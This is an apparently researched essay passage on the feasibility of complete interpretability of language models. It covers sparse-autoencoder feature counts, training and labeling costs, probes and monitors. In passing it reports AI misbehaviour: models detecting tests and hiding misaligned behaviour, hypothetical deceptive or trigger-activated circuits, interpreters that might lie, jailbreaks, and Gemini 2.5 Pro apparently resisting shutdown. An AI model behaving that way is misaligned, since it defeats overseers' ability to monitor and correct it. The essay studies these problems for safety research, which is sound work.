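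The multi-layer dictionaries trained so far are much smaller than that. Each latent can write to every later layer, so in a straightforward version the compute and the number of weights grow with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues made the compute grow roughly linearly by skipping inactive latents, but the number of weights still grew quadratically. They found that these dictionaries still took much more resources to train than single-layer ones. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with at most about 500,000 latents. For the larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, they covered four layers at a time with about a million latents.

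Researchers may not have to train dictionaries from scratch for every version of a model. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues started from the dictionaries of the original models and adjusted them on conversations, which sped up training. A new model with a different width would still need new dictionaries.

Other suites are smaller still. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 dictionaries covering every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 21 million latents in total. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) still call a full suite "highly resource-intensive". Working at Alibaba with 14 GPUs, they covered every layer of two small Qwen3 models but only the first nine layers of the 8B model. Their larger dictionaries weren't always better. On the outputs of attention layers, those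 with about 65,000 latents restored the model's performance less reliably than those with 16,000. These were small projects meant to give other researchers useful tools, so they don't show how much a leading AI company could do if it made complete coverage a priority.

Cheaper compute would lower the cost in dollars. Assuming the price of compute halves every two years, a project that costs 500 times as much as training GPT-4 did would fall to GPT-4's original cost in about 18 years. But cheaper compute also lowers the cost of training the next model, so it doesn't change the cost of a model's dictionaries relative to the cost of the model. Only better algorithms or smaller dictionaries can reduce that relative cost.

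Automated researchers could help most by doing work that people would otherwise do. Suppose an AI system spends 100,000 tokens investigating each of the million false alarms in a layer, at the same assumed price of \$1 per million tokens. That costs \$100,000 per layer and \$10 million for the model, in place of 8,000 years of human work. Such systems might also design better autoencoders, which could reduce the training cost. People could get a good estimate of a system's overall error rate by checking a random sample of its verdicts. But if only a handful of latents in a billion are dangerous, a sample of a few thousand will almost certainly contain none of them, so it can't show whether the system would recognize one.

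## The arguments that complete interpretability is hopeless or tractable

Public arguments about whether complete interpretability is feasible rarely estimate the resources it would take. They tend to rest on an estimate of how many features a model has, or on a general reason to expect very many. Estimates from toy networks, theorems and trained dictionaries support different conclusions.

### Where the large numbers come from

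When OpenAI announced its GPT-4 dictionary in June 2024, it wrote that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model may take "billions or trillions of features". A billion is about 60 times the number of latents in that dictionary, and a trillion is about 60,000 times. OpenAI gave no calculation and didn't mention toy models or capacity theorems. Just before giving the estimate, it admitted that the dictionary's reconstruction made GPT-4 perform like a model trained with a tenth of the compute. OpenAI may simply have inferred that a dictionary that loses this much must be far too small.

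OpenAI wrote that scaling this far would be "challenging", but it didn't call the task hopeless either. It hopes interpretability will one day give strong assurances about how models behave.

We can roughly check OpenAI's range with the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet. Suppose the $n$-th most common concept occurs about once per $n$ tokens, and a model trains on 10 trillion tokens. The ten-billionth concept then occurs about 1,000 times in the training data, and the trillionth only about ten times. A model could plausibly learn a separate feature from 1,000 examples, but ten seem too few in most cases, so billions of features are plausible and trillions look doubtful. The limit on computed features is similar, at about 30 billion for a model with a trillion parameters if the unknown constant is 1. Neither check is strong, because the first extrapolates far beyond the dictionaries Anthropic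 tested and the second depends on that constant.

A popular article from 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, comes closer to arguing from a toy network. It describes the experiment in which Elhage and colleagues gave a network with 30 dimensions 400 features to represent, and explains superposition as a small AI simulating a bigger one. It then quotes Bricken and colleagues on scaling up. An autoencoder with 100 latents per neuron, for a layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters, and training it might take more compute than training the original model. The article concludes that even beginning to interpret GPT-4 would take an interpreter of about the same size.

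The 20 billion figure comes from an example in which Bricken and colleagues picked 100 latents per neuron, not from the toy network. That gives a million latents, each with two directions of 10,000 numbers. The toy network would have suggested far fewer latents. Its tightest regular arrangement, the square antiprism, holds eight features in three dimensions. At that ratio, a layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 27,000 features, which is fewer than in the dictionaries researchers routinely train. Taken at face value, the toy count therefore implies a short list of features, but it isn't a good estimate for a language model, whose features are probably much rarer than those in the experiment.

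Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the whole field rests on a flawed assumption. They don't use a feature count. Their main argument is about compression and needs a separate test.

### From many features to a hopeless task

An argument that a complete list is hopeless because there are too many features needs premises like these:

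1. A layer has room for an astronomical number of features.
2. A trained model fills most of that room.
3. A safety claim requires researchers to find and check every feature.
4. No realistic budget could cover that many.

The claim that a model has room for a huge number of features is true under some conditions. Theorems show that a space can hold exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions, but it can hold far fewer features if dozens are active at once and each has to be read reliably with a weighted sum.

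The claim that models have as many features as they can represent is much weaker, because an upper limit doesn't show how many features a model actually has. Toy networks do represent many features, but only because researchers give them more than they can represent. A network with 30 dimensions and only 20 features to learn would have dimensions left over. Whether language contains enough useful features to fill a layer depends on language and training, and can't be determined from a theorem about how many features could fit.

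Trained dictionaries are better evidence for a large count, since even the largest one for Sonnet lacked latents for many London boroughs. But if some of Sonnet's knowledge is tacit, in Smith's sense, a missing latent doesn't always mean that the dictionary missed a feature, so the missing boroughs suggest a larger count but don't establish one.

Researchers need every feature to show that no dangerous mechanism exists anywhere in a model, but they don't need every feature to support narrower claims.

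People most often leave out the premise about cost. Language models can already label features fairly cheaply, so labeling a billion of them is less hopeless than it would be if a person had to read every entry. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, estimated that its method could label 1.5 million latents from GPT-2 for about \$1,300 with Llama 3.1, or \$8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about \$200,000. The table applies the same prices per latent to larger dictionaries.

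| Labeling method | 1 billion latents | 1 trillion latents |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods | \$130 million | \$130 billion |
| EleutherAI's, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | \$6 million | \$6 billion |
| EleutherAI's, with Llama 3.1 | \$0.9 million | \$0.9 billion |

These prices may not carry over to a much larger model, whose latents could be harder to explain. They also leave out training the dictionaries, which came to between a tenth of GPT-4's training compute and 500 times as much for a billion latents in each of 100 layers, depending on the design. A billion latents per layer is therefore not clearly hopeless. A trillion per layer would take at least a thousand times as much compute with the same design, which looks out of reach without much better methods.

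Checking also depends on whether the interpreter can be trusted. Astral Codex Ten raises the problem that people would have to automate the work with a capable model, which might itself be plotting and give false answers. The post suggests that a model could perhaps be too simple to plot but still able to interpret a more dangerous system. If that isn't possible, a larger budget would buy more labels but wouldn't make them more trustworthy.

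### Terabytes of weights and a kilobyte of explanation

The argument about compression doesn't depend on how many features there are. In outline, Hendrycks and Hiscott reason as follows:

1. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes.
2. An explanation is useful only if a person can grasp it, which limits it to perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte.
3. Compressing a model that much loses the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer.
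4. Edge cases are often where the risks are.

They add that if a short explanation existed, the model itself could probably be much smaller. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who made a similar point about image recognition in 2018. He said that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago.

This is a strong argument against summarizing a whole model in a paragraph, but a list of features isn't a summary. A billion labels of one kilobyte each would take up a terabyte, about as much as the model's weights. Nobody could remember the whole list, but people could search it and check it with software, as they do with other records too large to read.

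A statement about a model can also be short even if the model isn't. "This program never deletes a file" could be true of a program with millions of lines of code, though the evidence for it might be very long. So the conclusion people read has to be short, but the analysis behind it may not have to be. The remaining objection is that people would have to trust a long analysis that none of them could follow in full.

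The point about edge cases holds up better. Rare concepts are the ones that Sonnet's dictionaries missed, and reconstruction error hardly registers such gaps.

Labels can also fail on unfamiliar text. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 study of a neuron in BERT, an older language model. The sentences that activated the neuron most strongly had a clear pattern in one dataset, but in a different dataset it responded most to other kinds of sentences. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components involved in one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Both cases suggest that a label can be accurate for the text researchers examined but wrong for other text, which a safety claim also has to cover.

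Hendrycks and Hiscott take these and other disappointing results as a reason to expect little from the field. A poor record is stronger evidence against the methods that produced it than against all possible methods. Their examples include techniques for image classifiers that have little in common with sparse autoencoders.

They also compare models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. The comparison is imperfect because researchers can record every activation in a model and rerun the model with any one of them changed, which nobody can do with the atmosphere. Another difference is that higher-level descriptions work well for weather because forecasts mostly concern typical behavior, while a claim that a model will never deceive anyone concerns its rarest behavior, which is hard to learn about from averages. The alternative they favor, looking for meaning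 in patterns across many neurons, may be useful for controlling models, but it doesn't give a complete account of them either.

### A better argument for pessimism

A stronger pessimistic argument is based on how quickly the resources needed to find features increase as the features get rarer. It doesn't depend on knowing how many features a model has.

Suppose researchers want an even chance of finding any concept that occurs at least once per $1/f$ tokens. By the frequency rule, they need about $1/f$ live latents. They also need enough text to see each concept some number of times, $E$, which takes $E/f$ tokens. Substituting both into the formula for training a plain autoencoder on a layer of width $d$ gives

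$$12\,d\cdot\frac{1}{f}\cdot\frac{E}{f} = \frac{12\,d\,E}{f^2}$$

operations. Reaching concepts that are ten times rarer costs 100 times as much. Splitting the dictionary into many small experts might remove one of the two factors of $1/f$, but the need for more text would remain. The full argument is then:

1. A dangerous feature may be active only in very rare circumstances.
2. Each step toward rarer features costs far more than the one before.
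3. No known test shows when the list is complete.
4. So researchers will run out of money before they can show that nothing dangerous is missing.

This argument works whether a model has 100 million features or 100 billion, as long as some of them are too rare to find. It also allows for knowledge that isn't stored as features. Hendrycks and Hiscott give the example of a driver who picks one parking spot over the next and can't say why, because too many small influences went into the choice. If a model makes some of its decisions that way, researchers couldn't find the reasons in any list of its features.

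The first premise needs the most evidence. A harmful plan might depend on a rare feature, such as one that activates only when the input suggests that nobody is monitoring the model. But it might also depend on common features, such as general ones for deception or secrecy, which researchers could find with a much smaller dictionary. Researchers could test this by training models to misbehave only in response to triggers of known rarity, then checking whether dictionaries of various sizes contain latents that reveal the behavior. If common latents revealed the behavior however rare the trigger was, the difficulty of finding rare features would matter much less.

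The argument would also need evidence that the frequency rule continues for rarer concepts, since otherwise the cost might rise more slowly.

### What the optimists were optimistic about

In their 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues called it "good news" for eliminating superposition that the limit in their toy model grows only in proportion to width. The remark sounds like a reason to expect a short list of features, but it was not about listing them.

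The other remark, under the heading "Phase Changes as Cause For Hope", is that superposition appeared and disappeared abruptly in experiments on toy networks. This suggests that it can be eliminated under some conditions rather than only reduced. Adding a penalty on the size of the hidden activations was enough to eliminate it in these networks. The penalty makes the network drop its less important features, which shortens the list of features but raises the loss.

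Elhage and colleagues expected a language model without superposition to perform much worse than one with it if the number of neurons stayed the same. They saw mixture-of-experts models as a possible way around this, because most of their neurons don't run on most inputs. Neurons for German, for instance, don't need to run on French text. Such a model could have many more neurons for the same amount of computation, so features would have less need to share them. They thought it was plausible that someone could build a competitive model without superposition, and that even a weak one would help research by providing a known set of features to test methods on.

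These are reasons to hope for a different kind of model, an approach that Bricken and colleagues later tried and rejected. They don't imply that an existing model has few features.

A more recent optimist, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that there may be "a billion or more concepts in even a small model". He did not explain how he derived the figure, which overlaps with OpenAI's range. He also wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. That number appears to be the total size of the largest dictionary, which had only about 12 million live latents. If Sonnet has a billion features and each live latent matches a different one, the dictionary covers about 1% of them.

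Amodei nonetheless bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models. He cited recent progress in tracing circuits and a test in which teams looked for a flaw that others had deliberately put into a model. He doesn't assume that anyone will find the other 99%. He writes that even if researchers knew all of a model's concepts and circuits, a gap would remain between that knowledge and its practical use.

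OpenAI and Amodei could agree on how many features a model has and still disagree about whether interpretability is feasible, because a diagnosis that catches most problems requires much less than a full map of those features.

### Squaring the width of Claude 3 Sonnet

The optimistic argument that does use a low count is in the discussion of *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*. A commenter guessed that Sonnet has a width of about 8,200 and squared it to estimate 67 million features. The commenter cited theory and memorization experiments to support this estimate, and called a dictionary of 34 million latents reasonable.

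The commenter was explaining why such a large dictionary made sense, and didn't claim that it was nearly complete. The post's author had been surprised by the size of the dictionaries. Assuming a width of 12,000, the largest had over 2,800 latents per dimension, while the author's own team had mostly used two. Even one of the skeptics in the thread thought that dictionaries needed many more latents than earlier ones had.

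To turn the estimate into an argument that a complete list is feasible, someone would need these premises:

1. A model can't have many more features than the square of its width.
2. For Sonnet, that limit is about 67 million.
3. Dictionaries are already close to that size.
4. Their latents are the features that the model uses.
5. Knowing the features is enough to judge whether the model is safe.

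An upper limit on the number of features could show that a complete list would be of manageable length. If someone proved that Sonnet has at most 67 million features, for example, researchers would know this without counting them. But the limit has to be low, its constants have to be known, and its assumptions have to hold for Sonnet.

The closest theorem is Adler and Shavit's limit on computed features, which is an unknown constant times the square of the width divided by the logarithm of the width. Sonnet's width is uncertain too, though *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* puts it, with reasonable confidence, at no more than 30,000.

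| Assumed width | Square of the width | Divided by the logarithm, constant set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8,200 | 67 million | 5 million |
| 12,000 | 144 million | 11 million |
| 30,000 | 900 million | 60 million |

With the constant set to 1, the results range from 5 million to 900 million. For the two smaller widths, the last column is below the 12 million live latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary. Perhaps the constant is larger than 1, or features from many earlier layers accumulate in the residual stream, or many latents aren't separate features. Any of these would make the 67 million figure unreliable.

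The estimate also implies, oddly, that the layer has no separate feature for anything that appears fewer than about 150,000 times in 10 trillion tokens of training data. If Sonnet had 67 million features with frequencies that follow the $1/n$ pattern, the rarest would occur about once per 67 million tokens. This cutoff would probably exclude many people and facts that the model knows about. The model may store those as combinations of features or in some tacit form, but then a complete list of features would leave out much of what it knows.

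Dictionaries are further from 67 million than the comparison with 34 million suggests. The 12 million live latents are less than a fifth of 67 million, and they cover only one layer.

Reaching the target wouldn't be enough if the latents were the wrong units. As in Smith's example of colored shapes, a dictionary with 67 million latents could contain many combinations of features and still lack the features themselves. Smith suggests that people expect larger dictionaries to solve the problem because scaling worked so well for language models, and he asks whether the same conditions hold for autoencoders. One reason to doubt it is that a lower loss makes a language model better at predicting text, which is what its developers trained it to do, whereas it makes an autoencoder's reconstruction sparser or more accurate, which isn't the same as a better explanation.

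Knowing the features also doesn't show how the model computes and uses them. Smith gives the example of a latent for Arabic, which might detect only letters of the Arabic alphabet or might also depend on grammar. Both versions could have the same label, but the grammar-sensitive one would be much harder to explain. Similarly, how the model computes a latent labeled "deception" could determine whether the latent detects a lie that the model tells in an unusual way.

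### What would make a complete list look feasible

The best argument for a complete list would use measurements in place of the theoretical limit. It would show that the number of features that affect a model's behavior levels off as dictionaries grow, and that researchers can afford to find those features and can predict what each one does.

Agreement between separately trained dictionaries wouldn't be enough to show that the number of features levels off. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals in one sample and seeing how many turn up in a second. For GPT-2 small, 94% of the latents in one dictionary had a close match in another of the same size. Treating the dictionaries as two samples would suggest that each had found about 94% of all the features. Yet larger dictionaries for the same layer captured information that smaller ones lacked. The method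 fails because both dictionaries tend to include the same common features and miss the same rare ones.

A more convincing test would use features that researchers already know exist. They could train a model on thousands of invented facts, each appearing at a chosen frequency, and confirm which ones the model represents as separate directions. They could then measure what share of those directions a dictionary finds at each level of rarity. If the share stayed high even for the rarest, and larger dictionaries added only finer versions of known features, a complete list would look much more realistic. Researchers would also have to check their labels on new kinds of text, by predicting the effect of changing a latent and then changing it. The published studies of the Sonnet and GPT-4 dictionaries didn't include a test with planted features.

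Amodei's case is easier to make because his goal is more modest. He wants a checkup that is very likely to identify a wide range of problems, and Anthropic's stated goal was to reliably detect most of them by 2027. This requires only that serious problems usually leave some trace that current tools can find, not a complete list of features.

The test he cites is relevant evidence for this, because several teams found the planted flaw and some of them used interpretability tools effectively. But one planted flaw isn't enough to establish a detection rate, and his description doesn't show that the tools were necessary. Stronger evidence would come from many such tests that include both planted flaws and flaws that arise in ordinary training, and that compare teams with and without access to the model's internals.

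Amodei also suggests that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. That would take far more coverage than his checkup. A checkup that finds 90% of problems would be very useful, but an attacker would need only one jailbreak that it missed.

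## Which research plans depend on a complete list

The number of features matters a great deal for examining all of them, but it hardly affects the task of detecting one. Most safety research on the internals of language models falls somewhere in between. To compare the main plans, suppose a model has 100 layers, a width of 8,192, and either ten million, a billion or a trillion features in each layer.

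| Plan | 10 million per layer | 1 billion per layer | 1 trillion per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full catalog: training compute, as a multiple of the GPT-4 estimate | 0.05 | 500 | 500 million |
| Full catalog: cost of labels | \$25 million | \$2.5 billion | \$2.5 trillion |
| A model with one neuron per feature: number of weights | 16 trillion | 1.6 quadrillion | 1.6 quintillion |
| Features active on one input: share covered by 12 million latents | all | 79% | 59% |
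| Probes for a few named concerns | no change | no change | no change |
| Concepts the model is ready to put into words | no change | no change | no change |

The catalog rows assume that plain autoencoders are used, that they need 1,000 examples of even the rarest feature, and that each label costs 2.5 cents. More efficient autoencoder designs might reduce the training compute by a factor of several thousand.

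### Plans that need every feature

If a model had ten million features per layer, a complete catalog would need dictionaries about as large as Anthropic's biggest for Claude 3 Sonnet, which had 12 million live latents. A billion features per layer would require a design that uses less compute than the plain autoencoder. With a trillion, there wouldn't be enough text. The rarest features would occur about once per trillion tokens, so collecting 1,000 examples of each would take 10<sup>15</sup> tokens, which is 100 times the training data of a model trained on 10 trillion.

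But a small total wouldn't guarantee success. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on synthetic data with known features. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

Training models with less superposition, which is meant to avoid this search, depends just as heavily on the total number of features. Elhage and colleagues suggest thinking of a network in superposition as a noisy simulation of a much larger network that has the same features and no interference. Removing the superposition without losing any features means building that larger network. If each feature has its own neuron, and each neuron has 8,192 incoming and 8,192 outgoing weights, ten million features per layer would take 16 trillion weights across all layers, 16 times as many as Kimi K2 Thinking has. A billion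 features per layer would take 1.6 quadrillion.

The mixture-of-experts design that Elhage and colleagues proposed would let a model without superposition run with less computation, but the model would still have to store all its weights. A developer could choose a smaller model that represents fewer features, and would then at least know how many neurons to examine. But those neurons might still be polysemantic, as Bricken and colleagues found when they eliminated superposition.

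OpenAI has tried a different approach with weight-sparse transformers, which are language models trained with most of their weights held at zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. If each neuron had 100 nonzero weights, a model with a billion neurons per layer would have 10 trillion nonzero weights instead of 1.6 quadrillion.

So far, this work has produced small models with unusually simple circuits. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary study, compares these circuits with one that other researchers found in an ordinary model in 2022. That circuit contained over two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of more than 1,500. In the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behavior of roughly similar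 complexity, and a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day. To check that nothing else was necessary, the researchers replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average over the training text.

Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, since his team trained new models instead of explaining an existing one. He also writes that neurons chosen at random from a sparse model are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his team isolated. This is a serious limitation for a catalog, which would have to include all the neurons. Gao accepts that the method can't scale to the largest models. He hopes first for an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and researchers might learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2. For now, that work doesn't depend on how many features a frontier model has.

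### Plans that look for something specific

Researchers can train a probe to detect a property they have chosen in advance, such as deception. On the model in the table, computing the probe's weighted sum takes about 16,000 operations per token, roughly a ten-millionth of the operations needed to run the model. The total computation for a set of probes depends on how many properties researchers want to detect, not on how many features exist.

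Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told 80,000 Hours that monitors for deployed models have to be cheap. If a monitor doubled the cost of running Gemini, Google would need twice the budget. A plain autoencoder with ten million latents on one layer would double the computation needed to run the model in the table. One with a billion latents would take about 100 times as much computation as the model.

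The total also has little effect on how accurate a probe can be. In Vompa's guarantee for random directions, the number of features appears only because every feature's reading has to be right at the same time. If just one reading matters, the required width is

$$d \ge \frac{2k}{t^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta},$$

where $k$ is the number of active features, $t$ is the permitted error and $\delta$ is the chance of failure. At a width of 4,096, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, a probe works with up to 96 features active at once, whether the layer has ten million features or a trillion. Real directions aren't random, but a trained probe can also adapt to the interference it meets.

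Google DeepMind tested probes against sparse autoencoders on a practical task, and the results led its team to put less effort into autoencoders. In a March 2025 update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe training classifiers to recognize harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B's chat version. The 4,046 training examples included jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. They tested the classifiers on 3,850 examples from different datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training data.

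Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single autoencoder latent could fit the training examples. Classifiers with about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the unfamiliar examples. The researchers had expected them to do well there, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. Adjusting the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the autoencoders' reconstructions also did worse, which suggests that the reconstructions had lost relevant information.

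Smith and colleagues don't know why this happened. Gemma may have no single feature for harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many features, or it may have one that the autoencoder failed to learn. Neither explanation depends on how many features Gemma has in total. A larger dictionary might conceivably help, but harmful intent isn't an obscure concept that a smaller one would be expected to miss.

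The autoencoders did help the team clean up its data by showing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether a request ended in brackets. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could detect such problems about as well.

Researchers can also change a chosen property without finding every feature. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of Anthropic's safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to zero, apparently because the model could tell it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers built a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations, and the measured rate rose to about 8%. Directions taken from sparse autoencoders did no better.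 The direction built from the prompts might also have contained something that caused misbehavior, which Google DeepMind's team considers unlikely but worth checking.

Somebody has to think of a concern before these methods can test for it, so they can't find the unknown problems that a catalog was meant to reveal. A successful probe is also weak evidence that the model uses what the probe detects, and Shi and colleagues put it near the bottom of their scale of claims about a feature.

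### Plans that study what is active now

Researchers can also use a dictionary to examine the features that are active on one input. The total does matter here, but much less than it does for a catalog. Suppose the $n$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $1/n$, and a dictionary contains the $N$ most common of $M$ features. The dictionary then covers roughly

$$\frac{\ln N}{\ln M}$$

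of all feature activations. With 12 million latents and a billion features, it contains only about 1% of the features but covers 79% of their activations. If there are a trillion features, it still covers 59%.

These percentages are probably optimistic for real dictionaries, because they assume that each latent matches a different feature. They also treat all activations as equally important, but the missing features may well be the ones that explain why a model behaved strangely on an unusual prompt. Even so, a dictionary that is almost useless as an inventory could often suggest good hypotheses about particular behavior. Google DeepMind still recommends sparse autoencoders for this kind of discovery.

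Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) narrows the search in a different way. It looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, including ones that never appear in its output. The method, called the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a layer's activations affects the final layer's activations for the current token and later ones. It averages this effect over 1,000 prompts:

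$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h}\right].$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector at the layer under study. Multiplying $J$ by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore has 100,000 such directions per layer, regardless of how many features it has. The researchers found that only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once.

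Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The direction for "Soccer" was strongly active just before the answer. When they replaced it with the direction for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They then repeated the experiment with many concepts, splitting the model's full representation of each into a part made of the token directions and a remainder. The token part typically accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while a change of the same size in the remainder did so in 5%.

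This makes the method useful for safety audits. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick". In other tests, words such as "fake" indicated that the model represented the scenario as artificial, and removing those representations sometimes exposed harmful tendencies.

But most features lie outside this set, which accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. A model can also use a property without preparing to name it. When the researchers asked Claude to continue a passage written in the past tense, it chose a suitable word, but "past" never appeared in the lens's readings. "Past" appeared only after they asked Claude when the events took place. The lens could also miss a harmful habit that works as automatically as grammar. The basic version misses concepts that take more than one token to express, although the researchers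 describe extensions that handle some of them.

### Why researchers changed course

Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had given up on complete reverse engineering as its main goal. It now chooses problems that seem important for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, concrete tests on current models that stand in for the real goal. It also tries simple methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist being shut down, the team read the model's written reasoning and traced the behavior to confusion over conflicting instructions, without needing to examine any features. Once the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

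The team gives several reasons why near-complete understanding still seems far off, including superposition across layers and the persistent error in dictionaries. Another is self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one part, so the experiment gives misleading results. A further reason is that models now work through long tasks with many steps and outside tools. The announcement contains no estimate of the number of features. The closest it comes is a footnote about a "long tail" of messy rules that affect a model's performance, which the team is willing to leave unexplained.

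If someone proved that each layer had only ten million features, that tail might look more manageable, but self-repair would remain, and so would the evidence that simpler methods often work better. The team's main claim is that interpretability can be useful without complete understanding. Smith and colleagues had made a similar point in March, writing that a decent approximation might be enough to detect deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals. They also doubted that a true set of concepts exists.

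Critics of the pragmatic program don't rely on a count of features either. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that scientists such as Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their discoveries would be used, so asking for a practical use in advance may prevent the most important discoveries. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) raises the concern that judging interpretability by task performance will favor methods that score well over methods that produce understanding. That risk is real, but some of Google DeepMind's proxy tasks test understanding, such as finding a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model.

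In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda writes that he used to believe interpretability was a realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive model can control what it says more easily than what it computes. He now thinks that people who make this argument hold outside tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Both have deep flaws, and he expects neither to be highly reliable against an AI far more capable than people. He still wants to use both, since they may fail in different ways.

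One of his reasons is that researchers can't easily prove that a model contains no circuit for deception. He asks how much of the model they would have to understand, and whether 99% or even 99.99% would be enough. The total number of features makes little difference to this problem. Understanding 99.99% of them leaves 1,000 unexplained if there are ten million and 100,000 if there are a billion, and in either case one involved in deception could be among those left. Nanda also suggests that large numbers of automated researchers might one day inspect every latent, so the amount of labor isn't his central objection.

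One commenter proposed avoiding the problem by running only the part of the model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out the rest, and any circuit they had missed would never run. They would no longer need to prove that their list was complete, but the model would perform worse, and this loss was large for the GPT-4 dictionary. Another commenter warned that reconstruction isn't the same as understanding, because latents may not mean what their labels suggest and their exact strengths could carry extra information. The proposal seems promising if researchers can meet a much stricter standard than reconstruction.

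Gao defends ambitious interpretability without claiming that the number of features is small. He argues that understanding why a safety method works makes it more likely to carry over to future models, or at least to give warning before it fails. He compares current methods to fixing software by changing settings until the problem goes away. A commenter on his post added that developers who train a model against a simple signal, such as a probe, may teach it to hide what the probe detects. If deeper understanding is harder to evade, it could be worth pursuing regardless of how many features a model has.

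Another commenter thought that full human understanding was impossible because AI systems contain far too much detail for one person to keep in mind. Even if people answered only one question at a time, a perfect answer would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. This requirement is close to the original demand for a complete list, and it applies even to a model with relatively few features.

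Gao prefers to measure progress with tests rather than with such a proof. In one strict test, which his team tried on GPT-2, the model has to run on the activations that explanations predict. He writes that every current method scores zero on the strongest tests, so researchers have plenty of room to improve before they need to know how many features remain. But very rare features barely affect average performance or reconstruction error. Researchers who want to rule out rare, dangerous behavior would need to test the explanations on inputs that trigger it, and they may not know what those inputs are.
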